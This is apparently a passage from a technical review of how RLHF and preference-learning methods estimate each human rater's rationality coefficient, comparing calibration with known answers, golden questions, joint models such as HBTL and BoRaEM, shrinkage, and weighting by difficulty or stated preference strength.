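This is the comparison formula above with the gap set to 1, because 1/P − 1 is the ratio of right to wrong answers. The method assumes that all raters share one reward function, follow the Boltzmann model and compare the same pair, and that the designer knows which item is worse. Because the gap is set to 1, only the ratios between raters' coefficients are meaningful, unless the designer also knows the actual gap and divides by it. The system uses the estimates to decide which rater to ask.

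They tested the procedure on two simulated raters with coefficients of 0.01 and 1. In each of 100 simulations, the system took 1,000 random actions, only some of which were questions to raters, and the researchers then rescaled the estimates so that the larger one equalled 1. The mean squared error was 0.061, or a typical error of about 0.25, which they describe as accurate. Because the rescaling fixes the larger estimate at 1, most of the error is in the estimate for the rater whose true coefficient is 0.01. The procedure can therefore distinguish a good rater from a nearly random one, but it can't accurately estimate the nearly random rater's coefficient.

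That matters for the three-professor example, which depends on knowing that one professor has a coefficient of 0.01. Even with the widest gap in that example, the designer would need about 13,000 answers to reduce the standard error to a quarter of that value.

Freedman and colleagues also apply the formula to medical tests for COVID-19, treating each test as a rater. From published detection rates, they derive coefficients of 0.36 for a symptom survey, 1.32 for an antigen test and 2.54 for a laboratory PCR test. With a gap of 1, these correspond to accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93%. But they use the coefficients in a simulated vaccine trial with a gap of 7.5 between its best and worst outcomes, where even the survey would be right 94% of the time. They seem not to have divided their estimates by the gap.

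### Test questions on crowdsourcing platforms

Companies that pay people to label data have long included questions whose answers they already know, often called golden questions. *Users as Annotators* (2025) lists them among the usual ways to estimate reliability, alongside agreement between annotators. It also notes that preference data often have no true answer to check against.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, get around this by choosing golden questions from the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain. In one version of their approach, an annotator's effort is a rationality coefficient between 0 and 1. The company estimates it from the golden questions by maximum likelihood and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough. The answer key isn't perfect. On most of the six data sets they checked, the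 reward model agreed with the recorded human choice on more than 90% of its most certain pairs, and some of the remaining disagreements may be the model's mistakes. If the key were wrong one time in ten, a perfect annotator would score 90%, which would imply a β × gap of only 2.2.

Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 people on the recruitment platform Prolific. Each person judged which answer was safer in nine pairs of chatbot answers, two of which were golden. Half the people saw golden questions that looked like all the others, while the other half saw the same two questions with an instruction to select a particular answer. The table shows accuracy on the seven remaining questions.

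| Golden questions | Passed both | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Looked like the others | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Openly marked | 90.3% | 83.3% |

If all seven questions had the same gap, the people who passed the disguised questions would have a coefficient about 1.7 times that of the people who failed. For the openly marked questions, the ratio would be about 1.4. This fits the paper's argument that test questions should look like ordinary ones. But with 45 people in each half, the difference between the two ratios could easily be due to chance.

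Two golden questions are enough to sort people into groups but too few to measure β. If both questions have the same gap, the maximum-likelihood estimate of β on a scale from 0 to 1 is 1 when both answers are right and 0 otherwise. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens to a hundred golden questions.

Using near-certain questions also limits what can be learned from the answers. The reward model gave the better answer in each golden pair a probability above 99.99%. If a typical annotator would choose it with the same probability, β × gap is at least 9.2, and the question can hardly separate a typical annotator from an excellent one. But for someone with a quarter of the typical coefficient, β × gap is about 2.3, which is close to ideal, so such questions are mainly useful for catching very careless annotators.

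Annotators can also respond to the test. With a fixed pass mark and many golden questions, a careful annotator is almost sure to get the bonus, so they can save effort by being a little less careful. Liu and colleagues show that as the number of questions n grows, the annotator's best effort level moves towards the pass mark, where the result stays uncertain. If effort didn't respond to the test, this uncertainty would shrink exponentially with n. When the company sets the contract to keep effort at the level it wants, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n).

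### Do people adopt an assigned reward?

The main objection to calibration is that people may not answer according to the reward they are given. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one can "incept" a reward into a person's head. If people misunderstand the reward or partly follow their own tastes, the designer counts some sincere answers as mistakes, and β̂ is too low. Shejole and colleagues avoid this problem by estimating β and the rewards together, but they can then recover β only up to scale.

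People seem able to adopt a simple reward. In *CRED* (2026), participants compared robot movements under instructions that defined the reward, such as to keep the robot arm from passing over electronics. The best learning method recovered rewards whose median correlation with the assigned ones was 0.97, which would be very unlikely if participants had ignored the instructions. However, *CRED* used the known rewards to score the learner, not to fit β.

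A more complicated reward is easier to misunderstand. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a delivery game in which reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and roads, coins and roadblocks change the score slightly. People practised the game, compared pairs of short paths and took a comprehension test. The researchers discarded data from anyone who scored too low on the test or ever preferred a path that hit a sheep to one that didn't. This removed 19 of 49 people in one experiment and 33 of 60 in another. Fitting β only to the remaining people would probably overestimate β for the whole group, because the filter removes careless people as well as confused ones.

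Even people who understand the points may not compare totals. Suppose one path picks up a coin while driving three steps away from the destination, for a total of −2, and another drives three steps towards it, for −3. Someone who judges the quality of the driving prefers the second path, but a designer who compares totals counts that choice as a mistake. Enough pairs like this would give a careful person a negative β̂. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that, without special training, people's answers fit a model based on the quality of decisions better than one based on totals. When they changed the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", the answers moved slightly but significantly towards totals. An estimate of β therefore depends on how the designer words the question and calculates the gap.

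Extra care on test questions biases β̂ upward instead. If a person is right 92% of the time on questions they recognise as a test and 80% of the time on ordinary questions of the same difficulty, the fitted β̂ is about 1.8 times too high for the ordinary ones. Overestimating β is more dangerous than underestimating it. The obvious remedy is to disguise the test questions, but this is harder when the designer has to announce a new reward before asking anything.

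### Does a fitted value carry over to new tasks?

The best direct evidence is still the seven-person study, in which a β fitted on four rewards helped with a fifth on the same interface. In simulations by Ghosal and colleagues, the fitted β stayed nearly constant across rewards for demonstrators who undervalued future rewards, but varied more for those who were too optimistic about chance events.

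Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether a trained way of judging carries over to a new game with a different reward. People who had learned to add up rewards in the delivery game also did so more than an untrained group in the new game. People who had learned to calculate how far each path fell short of the best one showed no such change, and the researchers suspect that this harder calculation tired them. Each group had only ten people, and the experiment measured how well each model of judgement fit the answers, not whether β stayed the same.

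The scale ambiguity also returns when a designer moves from an assigned reward to a person's own. Calibration measures β per point, but nobody knows how many points a person's own preferences are worth. The unit-norm convention can fix the units, but people may still take different amounts of care over points on a screen and over something that matters to them.

Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) argue in *RLHF-Blender* that calibrating once at the start may not be enough, because feedback quality can depend on the task, the feedback type, the person's knowledge and the stage of training. They propose repeating the calibration, or mixing questions with known rewards into the ordinary ones throughout. They built software for such experiments but had not yet run a large user study.

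Continuous calibration needs many questions. Suppose one question in ten has a known answer and an ideal gap. Each block of 200 questions then contains 20 known answers, which give an estimate of β with a standard error of about a third of β. If the person's β halved from one block to the next, the expected drop in β̂ would be only about 1.2 times the standard error of the difference, too small to distinguish reliably from chance.

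## How can each rater's coefficient be learned when the reward is unknown?

Calibration requires a known reward, or at least some questions with known answers. Most preference data sets have neither, but many record which rater gave each answer. If the raters share one reward function, a learner can use these records to compare their coefficients.

### Ratios from shared questions

If rater A picks the better option of a pair 88% of the time and rater B picks it 73% of the time, their log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), are 2 and 1. A's coefficient is therefore twice B's, as in the earlier example.

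The raters don't all have to answer the same questions. If A and B share one pair, and B and C share another, the learner can compare A with C through B. The estimates are noisy, though. With 100 answers from each of A and B on the pair above, the estimated ratio of 2 has a standard error of about 0.55. People rarely answer one question 100 times, so practical methods combine evidence from many pairs.

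Extra pairs also test whether the raters share a reward function. If A's log-odds on another pair are 4, B's should be 2. If B's are −2 instead, no choice of coefficients explains both pairs.

If coefficients can be negative, the answers don't determine the direction of the ranking, because reversing the signs of all the coefficients and rewards leaves the predictions unchanged. In *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019) start their fit with every coefficient at 1 and acknowledge that this assumes most raters are trustworthy.

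Having a majority of honest raters isn't always enough to get the ranking right, because the first ranking follows the pooled answers. Suppose one hostile rater picks the worse option 99% of the time, while two honest but careless raters each pick the better one 55% of the time. If all three give the same number of answers, only 37% of the pooled answers are right. The model then ranks the options backwards and gives the honest raters negative coefficients. This solution fits the data as well as the true one, so more data of the same kind wouldn't correct it.

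### Models of an unreliable rater

Chen and colleagues proposed an early model, Crowd-BT, in 2013. Each rater has a probability η of answering according to the ordinary Bradley–Terry model and a probability 1 − η of giving the reversed answer:

P(A over B) = η × σ(gap) + (1 − η) × σ(−gap)

Here σ(x) means 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). A rater with η = 1 is as reliable as the model allows, one with η = 0.5 answers at random, and one with η = 0 answers backwards.

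Jin and colleagues instead give each rater a rationality coefficient. In their heterogeneous Bradley–Terry–Luce model (HBTL), a rater perceives each item's score with a random error, and a larger coefficient means smaller errors. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, HBTL becomes the Boltzmann choice model with a separate β for each rater.

The two models give similar probabilities on close pairs, where a Crowd-BT rater behaves like a Boltzmann rater with β = 2η − 1, but they differ on easy pairs. The table gives the chance of a right answer.

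| Reward gap | Crowd-BT, η = 0.9 | HBTL, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| 1 | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 86.2% | 91.7% |
| 6 | 89.8% | 99.2% |

Crowd-BT suits raters who sometimes click the wrong button no matter how easy the question is, while HBTL suits raters who struggle to tell similar items apart. Jin and colleagues object that Crowd-BT, unlike their own model, doesn't extend naturally to rankings of three or more items.

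They fit HBTL by alternating between updating the item scores and updating the coefficients. Finding either set is a convex problem when the other is fixed, so every local optimum is global, but the joint problem is not convex. They prove that the algorithm quickly approaches the true scores and coefficients from a good enough starting point, up to an error that shrinks with more data. However, the paper fixes only the average score, so the scale remains ambiguous and no algorithm can recover the true values themselves.

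In their simulations, nine raters compared 20 items. Three raters had one coefficient and six had another. The table shows Kendall's tau averaged over 100 runs. Tau is the share of item pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Coefficients of the three and the six | Answers per rater | No rater terms | Crowd-BT | HBTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0.25 | about 300 | 0.879 | 0.962 | 0.964 |
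| 10 and 0.25 | about 76 | 0.712 | 0.884 | 0.882 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | about 300 | 0.933 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
| 2.5 and 2.5 | about 76 | 0.820 | 0.803 | 0.807 |

Estimating the raters' reliability helps a lot when they differ greatly, but it hurts slightly when they don't, because the learner has more numbers to estimate from the same answers. The simulated raters followed HBTL exactly, but Crowd-BT did almost as well, so including some rater term seems to matter more than its exact form.

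Yamagata and colleagues also estimate rewards and coefficients together, and analyse how the accuracy of the learned rewards is affected by wrongly assuming that all raters have the same coefficient. They tested their method in a task where people advise an agent on its actions, and agents that used the jointly learned rewards performed better.

Assuming that all raters have the same coefficient distorts the estimated reward gaps. Suppose two raters with coefficients of 0.2 and 3 give equal numbers of answers about each pair. On a pair with a gap of 1, 75% of their pooled answers are right, and on a pair with a gap of 3, 82% are. A learner that treats them as one rater estimates log-odds of 1.1 and 1.5, which makes the larger gap appear only 1.4 times the smaller one when it is three times as large.

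The assumption also wastes data. Suppose one rater has β = 2 and nine have β = 0.2, and all give equally many answers about close pairs. The most efficient way to combine the answers is to weight each one by its rater's β. A learner that weights all ten raters equally needs about three times as many answers to reach the same precision.

### How BoRaEM works

Shejole and colleagues fit the same choice model as HBTL with a faster algorithm, BoRaEM. It uses expectation–maximisation, which alternates between estimating hidden quantities and using them to refit the model.

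For each comparison, let d be the reward of the chosen item minus the reward of the rejected one. The model's log-odds for the observed choice are η = β × d, where η no longer has its Crowd-BT meaning. The log-likelihood of the choice is −ln(1 + exp(−η)), which is awkward to maximise because β and the rewards are both unknown and are multiplied together inside a nonlinear function.

The algorithm removes the curve by attaching a hidden random number ω to each comparison. This number follows a Pólya–Gamma distribution, which statisticians designed for this purpose. If the learner knew ω, the log-likelihood would be a simple quadratic, apart from a constant:

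η/2 − ω × η²/2

**Estimate the hidden numbers.** The learner replaces each ω by its expected value under the current estimates:

κ = tanh(η/2) / (2η)

When η is 0, κ is 0.25. It falls to 0.19 at η = 2 and 0.08 at η = 6.

**Update the coefficients.** With the rewards fixed, the best β for each rater has a closed form, where the sums run over that rater's comparisons:

β = (sum of d) / (2 × sum of κ × d²)

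Suppose a rater has judged ten pairs with a gap of 1 and got eight right. Each right answer adds 1 to the sum of d and each wrong answer subtracts 1, for a total of 6. Starting from β = 0.8, κ is 0.237 and the new β is 1.26. Repeating the update gives β = 1.36, then 1.38. These values approach ln(8/2) = 1.39, the estimate that calibration would give with known rewards.

To update the rewards, the learner holds the coefficients fixed and solves a system of linear equations, one per item. Each comparison pushes the winner's reward up and the loser's down with a force of β/2. An answer from a rater with β = 1 pushes ten times as hard as one from a rater with β = 0.1, and a negative β pushes the winner down. The κ terms keep the rewards from drifting apart without limit. The system has exactly one solution with an average reward of zero if comparisons by raters with non-zero coefficients link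 all the items.

The learner repeats these two updates several times, then normalises the rewards and coefficients as described earlier and recalculates κ. It repeats this cycle until the average log-likelihood improves by less than one millionth.

### What the convergence theorem guarantees

No round lowers the likelihood, and the algorithm converges to a stationary point, where small changes no longer improve the fit to first order. This point may not be the best fit. For example, setting every reward and coefficient to zero gives a stationary point where the predicted probability of every choice is 50%. Reversing all the signs in the best solution also gives a stationary point.

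Shejole and colleagues prove a stronger result about the updates within a single round. Any local optimum of that round's quadratic problem lies within a bounded distance of the best one. The bound is small if one coefficient per rater and one reward per item can nearly satisfy all of the round's equations. The theorem does not show that the whole run ends near the true rewards and coefficients.

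Its conditions are also unrealistic. The proof assumes rewards between −0.1 and 0.1, where even a rater with β = 1 is right at most 55% of the time, but the algorithm scales the rewards far beyond that range. The proof also requires each rater to make several times as many randomly drawn comparisons as there are items, while assuming that no rater's comparisons form a loop, such as A with B, B with C and C with A. Loops are almost certain with that many random comparisons. The evidence for BoRaEM therefore comes from experiments.

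### Small gains on real data, large gains with spammers

Shejole and colleagues used two data sets with objective answers. In FaceAge, 4,091 workers made 250,249 comparisons of 9,150 photographs, each time choosing the older of two people. In the other, 624 workers made 11,763 comparisons of 472 reading passages by difficulty. The table gives the percentage of item pairs that each method ordered correctly.

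| Method | FaceAge | Reading passages |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, no rater terms | 79.01% | 68.04% |
| Crowd-BT | 79.17% | 70.02% |
| HBTL | 79.20% | 69.53% |
| BoRaEM | 79.21% | 69.59% |

BoRaEM improves on the model without rater terms by only 0.2 percentage points on FaceAge, and by 1.55 points on the reading passages, where Crowd-BT does better still. BoRaEM's clearest advantage is speed. It took 6.6 seconds on FaceAge, compared with 83 for HBTL and 138 for Crowd-BT.

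The gain on FaceAge may be small because the data set's creators had already removed workers who failed known-answer questions, which left few careless workers for a reliability estimate to correct for. The data set also has about 55 judgements per photograph, so many of the remaining mistakes average out.

The differences grew when the researchers added simulated spammers, up to 0.8 per original worker, or 44% of all workers. Spammers chose at random, always favoured one side of the screen or gave reversed answers, and a further test mixed all three types. BoRaEM and HBTL held up best on FaceAge, followed by Crowd-BT, while plain Bradley–Terry lost much of its accuracy.

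Reversed answers show why. Suppose the honest workers are right 90% of the time on some pair, and 44% of all workers give reversed answers. Only about 54% of the pooled answers are then right. A learner that detects the reversed answers can flip them and use them as more evidence. The spammers never outnumbered the original workers, so these tests don't show what happens when the majority assumption fails.

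In some fully simulated tests, the researchers drew coefficients uniformly between −1 and 1, so about half the raters were hostile. BoRaEM, HBTL and Crowd-BT scored well on these tests, but when raters are split so evenly, their answers alone can't reliably show whether a ranking or its reverse is right. The scores are therefore little evidence of how well the methods would work on real crowds when it is unclear whether most raters are hostile.

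### Few answers per rater

When Shejole and colleagues simulated honest raters with few comparisons, plain Bradley–Terry did better than the models with rater terms. In one of these tests, 500 raters made 2,000 comparisons, or four each. As the standard error in the previous section shows, four answers give almost no information about a coefficient, and a learner that relies on such estimates will give too much weight to lucky raters and ignore unlucky ones.

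The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves each uncertain estimate towards a common value. The standard formula is

shrunk estimate = w × own estimate + (1 − w) × group average

w = (true variance between raters) / (true variance between raters + sampling variance of the estimate)

Suppose the raters' coefficients average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and all questions have a gap of 1. With ten answers, the sampling variance is about 0.5 and w is 0.24. A rater who gets nine of ten right has a raw estimate of 2.2, which shrinks to 1.3. With 100 answers, w rises to 0.76, so the rater's own record counts for most of the estimate.

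BoRaEM shrinks coefficients towards zero instead. Its software adds 1 to the sum of κ × d² in the formula for β. If the rewards stay fixed, the rater who got eight of ten right gets 0.90 instead of 1.39, while a rater who got 80 of 100 right gets 1.31. A newcomer therefore gets less weight than an established rater with the same accuracy. This makes sense when many newcomers are spammers, but shrinking towards the group average uses the data better when most of them are honest.

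Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage towards the average to people who rate chatbot answers from 0 to 100. A reward model trained on everyone's preferences first scores the answers. Raj then fits a straight line for each person:

rating = slope × model score + offset + noise

Raj shrinks the slope and offset separately with the formula above. To estimate the true variance between raters' slopes, Raj subtracts the average sampling variance from the variance of the fitted slopes. If the result is negative, Raj sets it to zero, which gives every rater the group's slope.

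The slope is related to β but is not the same thing. If a person chooses between two answers by rating both in their head and picking the higher, their β is roughly

β ≈ 1.2 × slope / (standard deviation of the noise)

A rater who spreads their ratings twice as widely, but with twice the noise, has double the slope and the same β. Raj's method assumes that all raters have the same noise level. If that assumption holds, the ratios between raters' slopes equal the ratios between their coefficients. The offset does not affect β because it cancels when a rater compares two answers.

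Raj tested the lines on held-out ratings from 1,394 people in PRISM, a public data set of chatbot ratings. A single line for everyone had a typical error of 25.5 points. Individual lines reduced the error to 23.7 points without shrinkage and 23.3 with it, which is 8.6% less than the single line's error. Shrunken offsets alone reduced the error by 7.5% and shrunken slopes alone by only 0.7%, so the result is weak evidence that estimating β is useful.

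Raj's study is better evidence for shrinkage. Individual lines needed about 20 ratings per person to match the single line, while shrunken lines beat it from five ratings onwards. At around three ratings, even the shrunken lines did worse than the single line. Raj reports that shrinkage helped 72% of raters and hurt 28%, and recommends checking its effect on minority raters, because it moves the lines of people with few ratings furthest towards the average.

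The method left the share of correctly ordered pairs unchanged at 68.34%, because a positive slope and an offset can't change the order of one person's answers. In HBTL and BoRaEM, the coefficients affect the rewards, so they can change the ranking. On MultiPref, which records ordered preferences, Raj's formula predicted an 18% improvement but the actual improvement was 0.5%, so methods built for numerical ratings may not transfer to choices.

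### Careful raters with different values

All of these joint models assume that raters share one reward function. If a rater has a different one, the model can only fit their disagreement with a low or negative coefficient.

For close pairs, the formula for β shows how this happens. Let D be the gap between two options under the group's reward and g the gap under the person's own reward. With many answers, the fitted coefficient is approximately

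β̂ ≈ β × (sum of D × g) / (sum of D²)

If the person shares the group's reward, the gaps D and g are equal and β̂ is about right. If the gaps are unrelated, the sum of D × g is near zero, so β̂ is also near zero, however careful the person is.

Suppose most tenants in a survey care only about floor area and one cares only about brightness. If area and brightness are unrelated, this tenant gets a coefficient near zero, as in the earlier example of the flats, and so has almost no influence on the learned reward. If smaller flats tend to be brighter, the coefficient is negative, and the learner treats the tenant's vote for a small, bright flat as evidence that the flat is bad. Jin and colleagues model an adversary as someone whose scores are the reverse of everybody else's, which also describes an honest person with the opposite taste.

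The effect can also exaggerate a narrow majority. Suppose 60 people prefer A to B by 1, 40 prefer B to A by 1, and everyone has β = 2. Then 58% of the pooled answers favour A, so a plain Bradley–Terry model estimates a small advantage for A. A joint model fits the data better by giving the 40 dissenters a coefficient of −2, which makes their answers for B count as evidence for A. If the majority's coefficient stays at 2, the learned gap is 1, although the average gap across all 100 people is only 0.2. A model limited to nonnegative coefficients gives the dissenters 0, which removes their influence and produces the same gap.

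The successful tests of joint estimation use questions with correct answers, so they don't address this problem. Two of the tests concern the ages of people in photographs and the difficulty of reading passages, which have standard levels. In another, Jin and colleagues asked 199 online workers which of two countries has more people, and chose this task over film rankings because those depend on personal preference. These studies show that the models can find careless workers when questions have correct answers, but they don't show that low coefficients identify carelessness in questions of taste or ethics.

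Raj's results suggest that the confusion matters in practice. On PRISM, Raj attributes the variation in slopes mainly to differences in people's values and estimates a signal-to-noise ratio of 15.6. Some of these stable differences may instead come from how people use a rating scale. Still, if values produce most of the variation, a low slope would usually not mean that the rater was careless. Raj did not measure this on the other data sets.

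Demographic information doesn't solve the problem either. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, political orientation or fluency in English explained the slopes and offsets. Only the effect of gender on offsets was still significant after correcting for multiple tests, and it explained less than 2% of the variation.

Ignoring individual coefficients doesn't avoid the problem of mixed values. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot generally represent a population with several reward functions. They give an example with three answers and two equally common types of people:

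| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for one type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for the other type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

Answer 2 has the highest average reward. When people compare all pairs equally often, a learner with a single reward function ranks answer 1 above answer 2 if everyone has β = 1, but answer 2 above answer 1 if everyone has β = 0.5. When raters share one reward function, a common β changes only the scale, but here it changes the ranking. The higher β gives the worse result because it's harder to infer how strongly people feel from more reliable votes. At β = 1, the second type almost always prefers answer 2 to answer 3, so a larger reward gap between them could hardly add any votes for answer 2.

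Shirali and colleagues also prove that a learner cannot determine the average reward from anonymous comparisons. If each comparison is linked to just one other by the same person, the learner can make an approximate correction. With feedback from every type of person on every question, a learner can find the policy that is best for the average reward. However, any method that tunes a language model directly on such feedback, without first learning rewards, must discard every question on which the types disagree. They conclude that a designer who wants to use all the data would have to train separate reward models, which requires more computing and storage.

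### Separating values from noise

One check is to repeat some questions. A rater who answers at random agrees with their earlier answer half the time. A rater for whom β times the reward gap between the options is 3 agrees with it 91% of the time, whichever option they prefer. If a rater has a low fitted coefficient but answers consistently, different values are a more likely explanation than carelessness. The designer should space the repeats out, because people may remember their earlier answers, and swap the positions of the options, because a spammer who always clicks the left one would otherwise look consistent.

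Another approach is to fit each person's own reward function along with their coefficient. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues model each person's reward as a weighted sum of 16 to 29 predefined scores, such as measures of a summary's quality. They infer the weights and the temperature (1/β) from that person's choices alone, so disagreeing with other people doesn't lower a person's β.

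Since each person may give only a few answers, the method begins with a prior that favours equal weights and a temperature around 2, or a β of 0.5. In simulations that followed the model's assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time with ten comparisons and 89.2% with 25. But these intervals are for the weights divided by the temperature, so they don't show how well the method separates a person's values from noise.

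The temperature is also harder to interpret than in the ordinary Boltzmann model. Before fitting, the method rescales the score differences in each comparison so that the largest is 1. A close pair and an easy pair then look the same if their differences have the same proportions, so the fitted temperature depends partly on how easy the questions were.

A learner can fit a reward for each group instead of one for everyone or one for each person. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, argue that standard methods often mistake differences in people's values for noise. They group judgements by the reasons people give, an expert list of values or the raters' social background. Each group has its own adjustment to the reward model and its own temperature. If a judgement belongs to several groups, the model averages their temperatures.

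This lets a group disagree with the majority without being treated as careless. Grouping judgements also provides more data per temperature than fitting one per person. But the temperatures are not reliable measures of carefulness, because each group's rewards can change too, which brings back the scale ambiguity. And if a group is too broad, members with different values will still look noisy.

Even giving each person their own reward function doesn't distinguish carelessness from indifference. Someone who sees little difference between two flats picks each about half the time, as does someone who clicks at random. Adding known payments to the options can separate the two cases. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) does this in a model where each person has their own rewards and coefficient. The log-odds then depend on β × (difference in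 the person's own value + difference in payment), and the known payments fix the scale.

Suppose a tenant picks flat A over flat B 73% of the time at equal rent, and 50% of the time when B comes with a payment of €100. Flat A is worth €100 more to this tenant, and their β is 1 per €100. A tenant with the same β who valued the flats equally would pick each half the time at equal rent, and would pick B 73% of the time when it came with the payment. A tenant who chose at random would pick each flat half the time in both cases.

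This method doesn't need a shared reward function or known answers, but it measures β per euro. If €100 matters less to a rich tenant than to a poor one, the rich tenant will seem less careful even when both are equally careful.

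## Should the coefficient change from one judgement to the next?

Using a single coefficient per rater treats the person as equally reliable on every question. A rater comparing chatbot answers about medicines will almost certainly notice if one answer is rude, but may overlook a dose that is ten times too high, although the dose matters far more. A single coefficient averages over such questions, so the learner gives the rater's judgements too little weight on politeness and too much on doses.

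*Attention Limited Reward Learning* separates questions that are hard because the options are close in value from questions that are hard because the difference is difficult to see. Both kinds can split answers almost evenly. The paper explains this with rational inattention, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the effort of examining the options. In this theory, β is the inverse of the cost of information, so β is low when a difference takes a long time to check, even if the difference is important.

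The paper also tests for signs of β varying between votes, using 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two chatbot answers. If one β and one score per chatbot explained every vote, the log-odds of A beating B and of B beating C would add up to the log-odds of A beating C. Departures from this rule made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with about 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). But differences between people or prompts could also explain the excess. The excess is also small, since the best single set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits of information per vote.

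A learner can't work out β from a single judgement, and if it lets β vary freely from pair to pair, almost any reward fits the choices. To estimate β for each judgement, it needs other information, such as the difficulty of the question, the strength of preference the rater states, the rater's response time, or a language model's assessment of the chosen answer. The usefulness of each signal depends on where the learner uses the resulting number.

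### Inside the formula or as a weight on the loss

A reward model learns by adjusting its rewards to reduce a loss, which measures how badly they predict the choices. For one judgement, let the gap be the chosen option's current reward minus the rejected option's. A negative gap means that the current rewards contradict the choice. With β inside the choice formula, the loss is −ln σ(β × gap), where σ(x) again means 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). The judgement then pushes the two rewards apart with a force of

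pull = β / (1 + exp(β × gap))

The alternative is to leave the formula alone and multiply the loss by a weight w. The loss is then −w × ln σ(gap), and the force is

pull = w / (1 + exp(gap))

| Current gap | β = 1 | β = 0.2 inside the formula | Weight of 0.2 on the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.146 | 0.199 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2.5 | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.054 | 0.0013 |

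If the estimated reward gap between two options is 0, a judgement's gradient with respect to that gap is a fifth as large with β = 0.2 as with β = 1. At a gap of 5, if the rater chose the better option, the gradient is about eight times as large with β = 0.2. A rater with β = 1 would choose the better option 99.3% of the time at that gap, so widening it would barely improve the fit. A rater with β = 0.2 would choose it only 73% of the time, so widening the gap would still improve the fit. Keeping β = 1 and multiplying the judgement's loss by 0.2 instead makes the gradient a fifth as large at every gap.

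The two methods also produce different rewards. Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a factual error, which is so hard to spot that raters pick the accurate answer just 55% of the time. With β = 1, the best-fitting reward gap between the answers is 0.2. If the designer knows that β is 0.1 on such questions and puts that value inside the formula, the gap becomes 2, so accuracy counts for ten times as much. Weighting the comparisons by 0.1 instead leaves the gap at 0.2 and only makes it easier for other data to change it.

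Lowering β inside the choice formula is right when raters make random mistakes but still lean towards the better answer, but it can amplify systematic mistakes. If a false answer sounds more convincing, for example, raters may pick the accurate one only 45% of the time. With β = 0.1 inside the formula, the estimated reward gap between the accurate and false answers is then −2, and the model learns to strongly favour errors. Using 0.1 as a weight on the judgement instead gives a gap of −0.2, which is still wrong but does less damage.

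A designer can also model the mistakes separately. Xu, Ye and colleagues keep the Bradley–Terry model and give each comparison its own probability that an outside factor flipped the recorded answer. If that probability were above one half, the learner would count the judgement for the other option, whereas a β of 0 only makes the learner ignore it.

*RE-PO* (2025) instead estimates the probability that each label is correct and uses it as a weight. The estimate depends partly on the current model. For example, if 90% of labels are correct and the rest are reversed, a label that agrees with a current gap of 3 has a 99.5% probability of being correct, and a label that contradicts it has a 31% probability. This weighting reduces the influence of careless answers, but also of correct answers that contradict the model's mistakes.

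### Difficulty and disagreement

Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan (2024), in *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, adjust the Bradley–Terry model for how well an annotator's feedback is likely to match their real preferences, since annotators may lack the knowledge or time to judge an answer properly. In a setting where feedback was likely to be unreliable, their preference models gave more weight to qualities such as factual accuracy than existing methods did. The 55% example shows how such an adjustment can do this. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* that work of this kind estimates difficulty from clicks, time spent or a model's predictions.

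Difficulty is a property of the question, so everyone who answers a question gets the same β on it. The estimate of β can change how large a gap the learner infers between the options, but the learner will still rank the majority's choice higher.

The coefficient should also leave out difficulty that comes from close options, because the Boltzmann model already predicts more mistakes on close pairs. Suppose raters split 55–45 because two answers are almost equally good. With β = 1, the inferred gap between the answers is about 0.2. If the designer takes the split as a sign that β is 0.2 and uses that value in the formula, the inferred gap rises to about 1.

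Disagreement between annotators raises the same problem. Huang, Zong and colleagues, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, object that standard methods treat contested pairs like unanimous ones, so models overfit to inconsistent answers. A pair may be contested because the two options are close in value or because the difference between them is hard to see. If the designer can't tell which, it is safer to give the pair less weight in the loss than to lower β in the choice formula, because a lower β inflates the estimated reward gap.

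### Stated strength of preference

Many annotation projects ask people how much better the chosen answer is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) coded "slightly better", "better" and "much better" as m = 1, 2 and 3, and tried two ways of using m. One multiplied the loss by m. The other subtracted m from the gap as a margin, making the loss −ln σ(gap − m), so a stronger preference needed a larger gap to reach the same loss.

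Wang and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 6,766 comparisons and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons. It scored 91.5 without the strength ratings, 91.5 with the ratings used as margins and 92.7 with them used as weights. Starting from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings raised these scores to 92.7, 93.0 and 93.7. The weighted model scored highest both times, but the researchers chose which version of each model to report by its RewardBench score, so some of its advantage may be luck.

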